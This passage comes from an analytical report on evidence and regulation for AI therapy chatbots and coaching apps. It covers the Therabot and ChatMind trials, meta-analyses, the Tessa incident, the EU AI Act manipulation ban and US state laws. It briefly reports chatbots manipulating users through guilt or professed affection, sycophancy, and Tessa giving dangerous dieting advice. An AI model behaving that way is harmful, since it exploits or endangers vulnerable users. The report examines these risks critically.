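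The leaders wrote down their goals before anyone assigned them a coach, which is better. But 71% of them allowed the researchers to send those goals to their line managers. Someone who expects her manager to read her goals may well leave out "work fewer evenings" or "find a job I like". The human coaches may therefore have been very effective at helping people reach goals they were willing to show their managers, which agreements with sponsors ought to prevent.

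Side effects have had more attention, though mostly the pleasant ones. *The effects of a personality intervention on satisfaction in 10 domains* reports that people in the PEACH trial became more satisfied with parts of their lives as their traits changed. But an average can hide people who got worse, and *Interindividual Differences in Treatment Effects of a Personality Change Intervention* notes that little is known about how such effects differ between people. The published results also don't show whether friends and partners liked the change. Observers rated the personalities of 342 PEACH participants, and they could easily have been asked whether the person had become easier or harder to live with. A conscientiousness score would not show the employee's contempt for relaxed colleagues, which might even accompany a rise in that score.

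The PEACH researchers, quoted by Bownds, concluded that the approach could become a "low-cost and low-threshold prevention tool" for large numbers of people if policymakers recognise its benefits to individuals and society. That goes well beyond the evidence, because the trial tested people who had volunteered and chosen how they wanted to change. A government or health insurer that paid for personality change might not leave people that choice.

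None of these studies reports whether participants regretted the change. A high score at follow-up shows that a trait has persisted, but the person may not be glad of it. Someone who can't stop a new habit of checking her work four times would be counted as a lasting success. Researchers could ask all participants, including those who dropped out, whether they would make the same choice again and whether they have tried to change back. An assessor can ask an operator for answers to the same two questions from people who stopped using its AI coach at least six months ago.

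## Weighing the evidence from therapy chatbots and health apps

Few people regret becoming less depressed, so regret is less of a concern when assessing a therapy chatbot than when assessing a personality coach. Researchers have also run many more trials of therapy chatbots than of personality coaches. But those trials rarely followed anyone for more than three months, and few compared the chatbot with another kind of conversation.

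### The Therabot trial

The best-known trial is Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), which tested Therabot, a language model that a team at Dartmouth College had trained further on therapy conversations curated by experts. Therabot uses a form of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and action. The 210 participants, recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms, had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one of these.

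National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes a trial that randomly assigned 106 people to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the Therabot group got a daily prompt to use the chatbot. The prompts then stopped, but people could keep using it during the four weeks of follow-up. Only seven participants dropped out. The table shows the average fall in depression scores on the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27.

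| | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After four weeks | 6.1 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| After eight weeks | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

By the eighth week, people on the waiting list had improved more than half as much as the Therabot group, so an operator that advertised an eight-point fall would be taking credit for a good deal of ordinary recovery. Heinz and colleagues treat a fall of five points as clinically meaningful. The average Therabot user passed that threshold, but the part of the fall attributable to Therabot in this trial was less than five points.

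The other results were large by the usual standards. After four weeks, *d* relative to the waiting list was 0.84 for anxiety and 0.82 for concerns about weight. After eight weeks, these had fallen to 0.79 and 0.63.

Everyone in the Therabot trial knew which group they were in, and being told to wait may discourage people. About 27% of participants were also having other treatment. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reported that participants trusted Therabot about as much as people trust mental health professionals, but the trial had no comparison group treated by therapists, so the researchers compared participants' ratings with those of an earlier sample of therapy patients.

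In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff corrected only about one reply in 2,100, but that still comes to one correction for every eight users. At the same rates, an operator with 10,000 users would have to step in about 2,600 times. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and an operator that leaves out the staff can't rely on its result.

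### Compared with another conversation

Comparing a therapy chatbot only with a waiting list can't show whether people benefit from the therapy or simply from having something to talk to. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. For three weeks, 44 adults used ChatMind, an app that guides people towards small steps that might solve their problem. Another 60 talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 did neither.

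Compared with no chatbot, ChatMind reduced depression on the PHQ-9 by 0.47 and ChatGPT reduced it by 0.44. Neither had a statistically significant effect on anxiety, well-being or scores on a second depression questionnaire, and ChatMind did not outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

The trial was too small to prove that the two are equally good, and it could easily have missed a true difference of nearly 0.4 in either direction. Participants also weren't in psychiatric treatment, so the result may not hold for people who are seriously ill. Even so, a company that sells a specialised chatbot should be able to explain what it adds to a general assistant. That may well be safety rather than a bigger effect.

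*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a much larger trial from 2026, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. Licensed psychologists led the therapy groups for 90 minutes a week, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*.

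ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that Kai reduced anxiety by 2.17 points more than group therapy, with similar results for depression. Kai also reduced anxiety by 2.15 points more than being on a waiting list, so group therapy did no better than waiting. Perhaps the groups suited these students badly, or too few attended. Either way, Kai outperformed a treatment that hadn't worked for anxiety, which is less impressive than outperforming one that had. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* calls the gains modest. Kai also had help from a human support team, which was available at all hours, according to a release on EurekAlert!.

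In the longest of these trials, 400 pregnant women and new parents from racial and ethnic minorities in the US were split evenly between a chatbot called Rosie and monthly children's books. After a year, anxiety and depression were almost the same in both groups (Yesil, 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). Rosie answers health questions and isn't a therapist, according to FindATrial's *A chatbot providing health information for mothers*, so the trial is poor evidence against therapy chatbots, though it is good evidence against assuming that any helpful chatbot will also improve its users' mental health.

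### What the reviews add up to

A meta-analysis pools the results of many trials. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 trials of chatbots that generate their own replies. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials of cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots, and in eight of them the chatbot chose from prepared replies. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a newer analysis of 20 trials. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students and separates weak comparisons, such as no treatment, from comparisons with another chatbot or a similar conversation.

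In the table, a positive number means that the chatbot group did better, in standard deviations.

| Review | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.43, not significant |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.03, not significant |
| The analysis Yesil summarises | 0.21 | 0.14, not significant |
| Students, weak comparisons | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Students, conversational comparisons | −0.17, not significant | No reliable benefit |

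The last row is based on only two comparisons, and its depression estimate is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a large disadvantage. Even so, its result agrees with that of the ChatMind trial. Chatbots probably reduce depression a little compared with doing nothing, but nobody has shown that therapeutic techniques add much to an ordinary supportive conversation.

Even the modest averages may be too high. The analysis Yesil summarises included 20 trials, of which 14 had a high risk of bias and two had a low risk. Its result for depression was no longer statistically significant when calculated with a stricter method. Zhang and colleagues found no trial with a low risk of bias, and estimated that clearly positive results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to get into their review.

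An average also hides how different the trials were. Zhang and colleagues' review includes trials of chatbots that helped students practise spoken English and of one that explained knee surgery to patients. The review's overall effect was 0.30, but its predicted range for the true effect in a new setting was −0.85 to 1.67. An operator therefore can't quote the average as though it applied to its own product.

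They also found that chatbots designed for company and emotional support had much larger effects than those designed for tasks (0.77 compared with almost zero). This will appeal to operators, but it doesn't show that friendliness caused the difference, because the two kinds of chatbot also differed in many other ways and nobody had assigned friendliness at random. In the month-long British trial that randomly varied a chatbot's warmth, warmth made no difference to people's emotional health.

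### Activity, diet, sleep and smoking

Apps that target everyday behaviour also have modest average effects. In a 2023 meta-analysis of 19 trials, Singh and colleagues found that chatbots added about 735 steps and one serving of fruit or vegetables a day, and 45 minutes of sleep a night. For smoking, the method seems to matter. A 2019 Cochrane review by Whittaker and colleagues found that text messages raised the share of people who quit for at least six months by about half compared with minimal support. If 6 in 100 smokers would have quit anyway, about 9 would quit with the messages. Smartphone apps showed no advantage over minimal support, though the review included only five trials of them and couldn't rule one out.

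Fewer studies show what happens when the support ends. *A Hybrid AI-Assisted Framework for Anxiety Support* cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials of conversational agents for mental health, in which short-term gains didn't consistently last. In a physical activity trial by Finkelstein and colleagues (2016) with 800 employees in Singapore, some got an activity tracker, and some of those also earned cash for walking more during the first six months. While the payments lasted, the cash group exercised the most. Six months after they stopped, the tracker-only group was still clearly more active than employees without a tracker, but the cash group no longer was.

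A change is more likely to outlast an app if it has become a habit, and forming a habit takes longer than most chatbot trials last. Lally and colleagues (2010) asked 96 volunteers to do a simple action every day in the same situation, such as eating fruit with lunch, and to rate for 12 weeks how automatic it felt. Among the 39 whose ratings followed the expected curve closely, the action took a median of 66 days to become about as automatic as it was going to get. The range was 18 to 254 days, though figures above 84 days are projections beyond the end of the study. Missing a single day made little difference.

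These were daily actions, but an employee whose coaching app has her open a report every Monday repeats the action only 12 or 13 times in three months. If the number of repetitions is what counts, she would need more than a year to reach 66. An operator that promises a new habit in 21 days should have to say which habit, and how often the user will perform it.

### Whether people come to want the activity

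Self-determination theory would predict the Singapore result. *Supporting Autonomous Motivation for Physical Activity With Chatbots During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2023) is one of the few studies to measure both behaviour and autonomous motivation, which here means how much people enjoy or value walking. Once a week for three weeks, inactive adults in New Zealand talked to a scripted chatbot about walking. The researchers made 12 versions of the chatbot by varying how it handled goals, whether it suggested trying something new, and whether planning a walk was compulsory, optional or left out.

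Autonomous motivation rose by a medium amount (*d* = 0.54), while the sense of being pressured didn't change. Median weekly steps rose from about 23,400 to 30,900.

No version clearly did better than the others. The theory implies that people respond better when they can choose whether to plan, but those who had to plan gained slightly more, by an amount that could be due to chance. Every participant had a chatbot, so the study can't show that chatbots caused the rise. The participants had also just volunteered for a study of walking, and they reported their own step counts from a fitness app.

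A bigger problem for the theory is that people who valued walking more at the end weren't walking more that week (*r* = 0.05). Confidence in being able to walk when tired or busy was slightly more closely related to walking (*r* = 0.20). The researchers suggest that pandemic restrictions may have kept people from acting on their motivation. They still expect motivation to matter in the long run, but they didn't follow anyone long enough to test this.

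Newer trials have done little to settle this. In an experiment on goal-setting chatbots, Schimpf and colleagues found that better plans didn't make people more committed to them. Kuta and colleagues measured symptoms and well-being, but not whether participants had come to value what they were doing. A sensible trial for an operator that promises lasting change would measure motivation at the end of coaching and behaviour a year later.

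### Measures that stand in for the outcome

Operators often have figures for something other than the health of everyone who started, and those figures can all be accurate and still mislead.

The most common substitute for measuring change in users is measuring how much they use the product. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested an app from Limbic, the company listed first among the paper's affiliations. According to the blog post *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, people used the app 2.4 times as much as a digital workbook, and for 3.8 times as long. Greater use matters if the material works. The post also reports that people who used the personalised features had larger falls in anxiety, but they had chosen to use those features, so the features may not be the cause. In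 the trial of Rosie, mothers who used the chatbot more slept longer but were also more anxious, perhaps because the chatbot worried them or because worried mothers had more questions.

Expert approval is another substitute. Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (November 2026), most of them at Google Research, described a coach that uses data from wearable devices. It calculates a "health age" from heart rate, sleep, steps and more vigorous activity. A model trained on data from about 97,000 people predicts how a user's readings would change if she walked more or slept longer, and a language model turns the most promising and feasible option into a 12-week plan.

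Professional lifestyle coaches compared these plans with ones based only on a person's past data, without knowing which was which. They preferred them 71.4% of the time, and in 71.0% of comparisons they thought people would be more likely to stick to these plans. Doctors judged the exercise limits safe in 99.2% of their ratings, compared with 97.6% for the other plans.

Nobody followed any of the plans. The experts reviewed them using old records, and Lee and colleagues reasonably present the results as grounds for a trial. Coaches may guess better than laypeople whether users will follow a plan, but they are still guessing. The health age is also a problematic measure of success because its formula includes steps and sleep. A user who follows the plan will usually lower her health age whether or not she becomes healthier. The score does help predict who will develop heart disease or diabetes,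 but that doesn't prove that raising someone's step count will prevent either.

Ratings of therapy chatbots can mislead in the same way. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that researchers scored a chatbot on a scale meant for human therapists. The chatbot did well on empathy but less well at fitting CBT techniques to the individual. Such scores can reveal bad practice early, but a session that looks like good therapy can still leave the patient no better.

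The short-term rewards that adaptive systems learn from are also substitutes for lasting health. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) calls whether they lead to durable health "a separate question". Suppose an app learns from the steps users take in the half hour after a prompt, and its afternoon prompts add 300 steps. If users then skip their evening walk, the app has moved their exercise to the half hour it measures. Even a real rise in activity may not improve health. In the Singapore trial, employees with trackers were more active, but their weight and blood pressure didn't improve. LowSalt4Life 2 judges success by sodium intake rather than by a short-term reward.

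Finally, as with PEACH, results may describe only the people who stayed. Of the 44 people assigned to ChatMind, 17 completed all their sessions. If those 17 had improved by five points and the other 27 by one (invented figures), the average improvement would be about 2.5, but an operator could truthfully advertise five for people who "completed the programme". Kuta and colleagues noticed that more people were dropping out of the ChatMind group than out of the others, so they based their main results on everyone assigned to each group. The motivation experiment's results cover only the 102 people who finished, out of 124 who started. Zhao adds that in an adaptive system a missing response may mean that the user has given up, so software that treats missing responses as neutral will not detect these failures.

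### Recording harm

Researchers can't find harm in a trial if they don't look for it, and the analysis Yesil summarises found minimal reporting of safety. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes an August 2026 review of 119 papers on how chatbots might damage mental health. The review lists 22 kinds of harm but concludes that it remains unclear how often problems such as sycophancy occur and how they affect users.

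Small trials are especially poor at finding rare harms. Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents, but with only 44 people using ChatMind, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 15. A company with a million users needs far better evidence about harms such as suicide, and no trial of ordinary size can provide it.

If changes in depression followed a bell curve, the published figures for Therabot imply that roughly 3% of its users worsened by five points or more, compared with roughly 10% of people on the waiting list. That is reassuring, but researchers should count these people instead of leaving readers to estimate the number. They should also find out why each one got worse, because a chatbot could help many users while harming a few who would not have got worse on a waiting list.

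Dependence is even harder to detect, because heavy use is usually counted as success. One Therabot participant sent 1,557 messages, which could mean that the chatbot was helping a great deal or that the person was unable to stop. Researchers could ask users whether they have tried to cut down and failed, and whether they now see less of other people. They would learn more by taking the chatbot away for two weeks, though anyone who might be at risk would need other support.

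#### Tessa

The eating-disorder chatbot Tessa showed in 2023 how little a good trial can guarantee. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had tested it on 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder. Compared with a waiting list, it slightly reduced their concerns about weight and shape, and a small effect remained after six months. The version they tested gave only replies that people had written in advance.

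The National Eating Disorders Association, a US charity, offered the chatbot Tessa on its website. In May 2023, when the charity was about to close its human helpline, the activist Sharon Maxwell tried Tessa and published its answers. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, cutting 500 to 1,000 calories a day, and weighing oneself regularly. This advice could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder. The charity took Tessa down within days. Cass, the company running the software, had added generative AI after the research.

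The trial was sound, but it had tested a different product. Trial results apply to the version and safeguards tested, so an operator that changes the model, the instructions or the staffing has to show that the results still hold. The Therabot team later treated people at similar risk with a generative chatbot and reduced their concerns about weight, but its staff were reading the replies. Kai's operator also had people on call. Researchers seem to have learned to keep staff available, but it is less clear that companies will keep paying for them after the trial.

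### What an operator may claim

Zhao arranges the evidence for adaptive health systems in steps. Developers first justify the goal and the reward, then check whether past data can support a fair comparison. They use those data to estimate how well the system would do and to look for groups or conditions in which it would fail. They try it on people only after these steps, and they keep checking it after release. Zhao mainly objects that researchers describe good scores on past data as though patients had got better.

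An assessor can apply the same idea to advertising. The strongest claim each kind of evidence supports is roughly as follows.

| Evidence | Example | Strongest fair claim |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations, past data or expert ratings | The wearable coach | "Experts preferred our plans" |
| Users before and after, with no control group | The walking chatbots | "People who finished reported more motivation" |
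| Random choice of when to send a prompt | The first two months of LowSalt4Life 2 | "A prompt changes what people do in the next half hour" |
| Randomised trial against a waiting list | Therabot | "Users improved more than people who were waiting" |
| Randomised trial against a credible alternative | ChatMind against ChatGPT | "Better than the alternative", if it was |
| Randomised trial with follow-up after access ends | The Singapore trackers | "The change lasts without the product", if it does |

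The third and fourth claims also depend on the result. Every claim should state how long the trial lasted and who took part, and should cover everyone who started the trial. By this standard, ChatMind's operator could say that its app reduced scores on one depression questionnaire over three weeks, but not that it works better than ChatGPT. The wearable coach's operator couldn't yet say that the coach improves anyone's health.

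A higher grade of evidence isn't always necessary. A free app that reminds people to drink water can reasonably launch with before-and-after results, as long as its makers don't promise more than those results support. Zhao argues that the evidence required should rise with how immediate and irreversible an action is, so an app treating depression needs at least a randomised trial and a plan for emergencies.

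### Gains that users wanted

A lower depression score is nearly always welcome, but it may not be what the user came for. Someone might start using a therapy chatbot because she wants to speak to her sister again. Three months later she feels much better, partly because the chatbot has helped her stop minding that they don't speak. In a trial, she would count as a success. She might agree, or she might be dismayed when reminded of her original request.

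Researchers could test at little cost whether a chatbot gives people what they ask for. ChatMind begins each session by asking what the problem is and what the person hopes for, yet the trial's main outcomes were all standard questionnaires. A better trial would have participants write down their own goal, and anything they don't want to change, before the researchers assign them to a group. At the end, someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in would judge whether that person had reached their goal. If the chatbot group improved on the questionnaires but not on their own goals, the operator could claim that the chatbot benefited people's health, but not that it gave them what they asked for.

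In the motivation experiment, 42% of participants chose to keep the chatbot for another week. This shows that they liked it or hoped for more from it, but not whether they were glad of how they had changed. As with personality coaching, researchers should ask this of everyone who started, including those who left early.

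## What laws and professional codes require

An operator can break the law despite excellent trial results, or may comply without ever having run a trial. The rules depend mostly on where users live and what the operator says its product is for. A conscientiousness coach marketed as improving wellbeing at work is subject to far fewer rules than a chatbot marketed as a treatment for depression, even if the two send similar messages.

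### The European ban on manipulation

The AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5 bans a short list of practices, and the bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since 2 February 2025. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* divide the manipulation ban, Article 5(1)(a), into four conditions.

| Condition | Meaning | The employee's app |
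|---|---|---|
| Supply or use | Someone puts the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Probably met if the chatbot tells her it misses her, but not by a reminder she chose |
| Distortion | The technique appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, and she makes one she otherwise wouldn't have made | Arguable if guilt gets her to answer messages at night |
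| Significant harm | Her changed behaviour causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to | Doubtful, unless her health suffers |

All four conditions must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between the technique and the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the national authority, including the employee, a colleague or a charity.

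The second condition is fairly broad. The Act's *Recital 29* includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist, which is closer to Sax's account of manipulation than to Susser and colleagues'. The company needn't intend any harm, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The recital makes some allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that a company couldn't reasonably foresee. An operator that trains a coach on its users' ratings can't easily claim this allowance, because Williams and colleagues showed in 2024 that such training can produce manipulation.

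Most objectionable coaching will escape the ban because of the fourth condition, significant harm. The recital describes this as a sufficiently important effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. It includes harm that accumulates over time, so coaching can meet the condition even if no single message does much damage. But if the employee has come to despise her relaxed colleagues and is in good health, she has probably suffered no such harm. The moral objection is that she would have refused the change if anyone had asked her, and the Act doesn't require anyone to ask. The Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violating them carries the highest fines.

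A second ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it requires significant harm, but it doesn't require a manipulative technique. The guidelines' example, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, is a therapeutic chatbot that exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to get them to buy expensive medical products. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, although it may be what makes a user easiest to exploit.

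The guidelines show how the European Commission will apply the law, but they aren't binding, according to its announcement of them (2025). The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the law.

#### Therapy, and stress at work

Good therapy can look like manipulation, as when a therapist treating a phobia presses a frightened patient to stay in a situation he badly wants to leave. Under Recital 29, the bans should therefore not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment of a mental disease, that follows medical standards, for example on explicit consent. This exemption comes close to the test of endorsement, but it covers only patients. A coach for healthy adults treats no disease, and an operator that denies providing healthcare, as Slingshot AI does in Ash's terms, will struggle to claim the exemption.

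Article 5 also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inference from biometric data such as a voice or a heartbeat. ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* says that a system may measure stress to improve patients' wellbeing, but that secretly tracking employees' stress to detect burnout or depression could be illegal. An employer's AI coach is less likely to break the ban if it just asks the employee how stressed she is.

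#### What has changed, and what else applies

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It adds bans on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. These bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The regulation does not change the bans on manipulation and exploitation.

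Since August 2026, operators have also had to make sure that users know they are talking to an AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, users who are distressed or at risk of becoming attached may need continuing reminders rather than a single notice. From August 2028, a chatbot that counts as a medical device and needs outside certification will also have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Software intended to manage depression counts as a medical device, unlike software intended only for lifestyle and wellbeing.

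The principle of purpose limitation in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, bears directly on goal substitution. It bars a company that collects personal data for one purpose from reusing them for an incompatible one. An employer that used coaching conversations to choose whom to dismiss would very probably break this rule. But the rule protects only personal data, and an employer could still influence an employee's goal without seeing any of her data.

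### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, which Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to consider. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban any trader from running an online interface in a way that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. Traders would have 12 months to comply once the law entered into force.

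This ban would not depend on significant harm, so it would cover much that the AI Act misses. The proposal also treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A company whose chatbot makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye could then be breaking consumer law even if she spends no more money. Users could also count as vulnerable because of their circumstances, if these are serious enough to impair their judgement, as a recent bereavement might be.

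The proposal also addresses addictive design. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another recent one on children's safety are the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative part. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that users would be able to turn off addictive features. The employee could then turn off her streak, but only if she thought of it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal leaves too much to users. The objection is especially strong for coaching, because people who feel compelled to keep up a streak are the least likely to turn it off.

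The proposal protects consumers, and it isn't obvious that an employee counts as one when she uses a coach her employer bought for her work.

### American laws on AI therapy

The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against BetterHelp, and the states regulate who may practise a profession. Since 2025 several states have used their power over professions to restrict AI therapy, though their laws forbid different things.

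| What the law restricts | Example | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offering therapy | Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Nobody may offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Letting AI act for a clinician | The same Illinois act | A licensed professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions |
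| Claiming to provide care | Nevada, Assembly Bill 406 (2025) | A company may not represent its AI as able to provide professional mental health care |
| Implying a licence | California, Assembly Bill 489 (2025) | AI may not use titles or phrases which imply that a licensed person is providing the care |
| How a chatbot operates | Utah, House Bill 452 (2025) | A mental health chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and its supplier may not use what users tell it to target advertisements |

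Nevada also forbids companies to offer AI specifically programmed to provide what would count as professional care if a person provided it. Illinois defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health, but exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to be therapy. Whether an app is allowed may therefore depend largely on how its operator describes it. In Illinois, the employee's app could teach her to plan her week, but its operator should get legal advice before promising to relieve her anxiety about it.

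The Illinois act bars AI from conversing with clients, and a company can't comply just by having a clinician on staff. Even a licensed psychologist who read every reply before the chatbot sent it would probably be breaking the rule.

Counts of these laws differ because they include different kinds of law. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. It leaves out Utah, which regulates such chatbots without banning them, and California, which restricts what they may call themselves. A list of every state with some rule on chatbots and mental health would be longer, while another list might exclude laws that only restrict advertising or haven't taken effect. An assessor should read the statute of each state where the product has users, because "ban" in a headline can refer to any of the first four rows.

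Restrictions on titles are also hard to enforce on platforms that host many characters. Seven months after California's rule took effect, CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026) reported that anyone could still chat with a character called "Psychologist" that described itself as an expert in empathy.

Only Utah's advertising rule deals directly with goal substitution, and it covers just one form. None of the five rules in the table would stop a lawful coach from serving the payer's goal.

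### Medical device or wellness product

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Federal law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. Under the FDA's guidance on general wellness products, which it reissued in January 2026, a product must be low-risk and its maker must intend it only for general wellness. A product that helps people relax or manage stress can qualify, but one intended to treat an anxiety disorder or an eating disorder can't.

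Under a separate policy, the FDA generally chooses not to enforce the device rules against a middle group of low-risk software, such as an app that gives people with diagnosed depression or anxiety a daily coping skill to practise. A company can therefore sell such an app without the FDA ever examining whether it works.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health, including a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression. The FDA had not then authorised any such device. The committee can advise but can't make rules, and how strictly the FDA regulates a product still depends on its intended use and risk. An operator can therefore get lighter regulation largely through how it describes its product, for example with a label like Ash's "consumer wellbeing app". The FDA can also consider a company's advertising, and an assessor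 should send it any advertisements that contradict the label.

A product that counts as a medical device is reviewed for whether it is safe and does what its maker claims. That review would address the questions about trials, but a device could pass it and still pursue a goal the user never chose.

### The British Airlock

Britain draws a similar line between medical and other purposes. On 23 November 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and NICE, the body that evaluates treatments for the health service, opened a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where regulators and companies work through how existing rules should apply to new products. The MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) invites companies to apply. Clinicians and people who have had mental health problems will also take part. Together, the participants will try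 to identify what evidence such products should need and which safeguards are proportionate.

The Airlock does not ban anything or create new duties for companies outside it. NICE will do its part of the work in a unit that tests methods without affecting its live evaluations. If an operator says it is "in the Airlock", that therefore means regulators are studying its product, not that they have approved it.

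According to research cited in the announcement, 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The announcement also acknowledges that medical device rules may not apply to some of these chatbots. The Airlock will be most useful if it helps regulators decide which chatbots the rules cover. It is less likely to help with coaches that nobody claims are medical. Those coaches are still subject to British consumer law, which bans misleading and aggressive practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

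### Whether to ban AI therapy

Supporters of bans can point out that patients can hold a licensed practitioner accountable. When Earkick and Youper disappeared from app stores, their users had no licensing board to complain to. Regulators also can't wait for ordinary trials to reveal rare harms such as suicide. Someone in a crisis is badly placed to judge whether a fluent chatbot is competent.

Opponents of the bans reply that many people would get no help without a chatbot. A human therapist may cost too much or have a waiting list of months, and the trials suggest that chatbots reduce depression a little compared with waiting. Bans can also push people towards worse products. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that people in Illinois who downloaded Ash got a message from its maker asking them to email their legislators. The company complained that the law had banned apps like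 Ash and left unregulated chatbots alone. It had an interest in saying so, but the complaint has some merit. Nevada's ban on services covers AI "specifically programmed" to provide care, so a general assistant that millions of people confide in can stay on the market more easily than a specialised product with a crisis protocol.

The case for banning false claims is strong, since nobody loses access to help when a chatbot stops calling itself a psychologist. A ban on the service itself is harder to defend if it has no exception for products that have passed a safety review. Illinois could, for example, allow an FDA-authorised chatbot if a clinician is responsible for each patient. That would keep the accountability the ban's supporters want and give companies a reason to run proper trials instead of relabelling their products.

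### What the professions ask for

Professional codes match the moral tests more closely than most laws do, but they have much less force. The International Coaching Federation (ICF) has published a framework and standards for AI coaching, which adapt the skills ICF expects of human coaches, such as agreeing on goals with the client, and add requirements for testing, privacy and security. ICF can discipline a human member who breaks its code of ethics, but a software company that isn't a member loses little by ignoring the standards.

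In November 2025 the American Psychological Association (APA) issued a health advisory on generative AI chatbots and wellness apps. The APA advises people not to rely on them in place of care from a qualified professional. It also asks developers to guard against unhealthy dependence, protect users' data, stop chatbots from posing as professionals and add safeguards for young and vulnerable people. The advisory covers wellness apps, which most of the therapy laws and device rules leave out.

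Passmore and colleagues propose seven principles for workplace coaching bots: continuous informed consent, autonomy, privacy, fairness, avoiding harm, accountability and alignment. The last principle needs to specify whom the bot is aligned with, since an agent aligned with company objectives, like CoachHub's, may not be aligned with the employee. The paper also compares generative AI to a domesticated pet. Owners are liable when their dogs bite visitors, so the comparison is another reason to doubt the paper's proposal on liability.

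The table compares these codes and the main laws with the three moral tests.

| Rule | Does the user endorse the change? | Are the methods acceptable? | Whose goal does the system serve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Not required | Bans manipulation and exploitation that cause or risk significant harm | Covered only if those bans apply |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act | Not required | Would ban manipulative interfaces for consumers | Covered if the operator misleads a consumer about it |
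| State therapy laws | Users can't waive the bans | Mainly concerned with who provides care and what they claim | Utah restricts the use of conversations for advertising |
| Medical device rules | Not required | Safe and effective for the stated purpose | Not covered |
| ICF standards and code | Client and coach agree on goals | Follows standards for human coaching | Coach, client and sponsor agree on roles |
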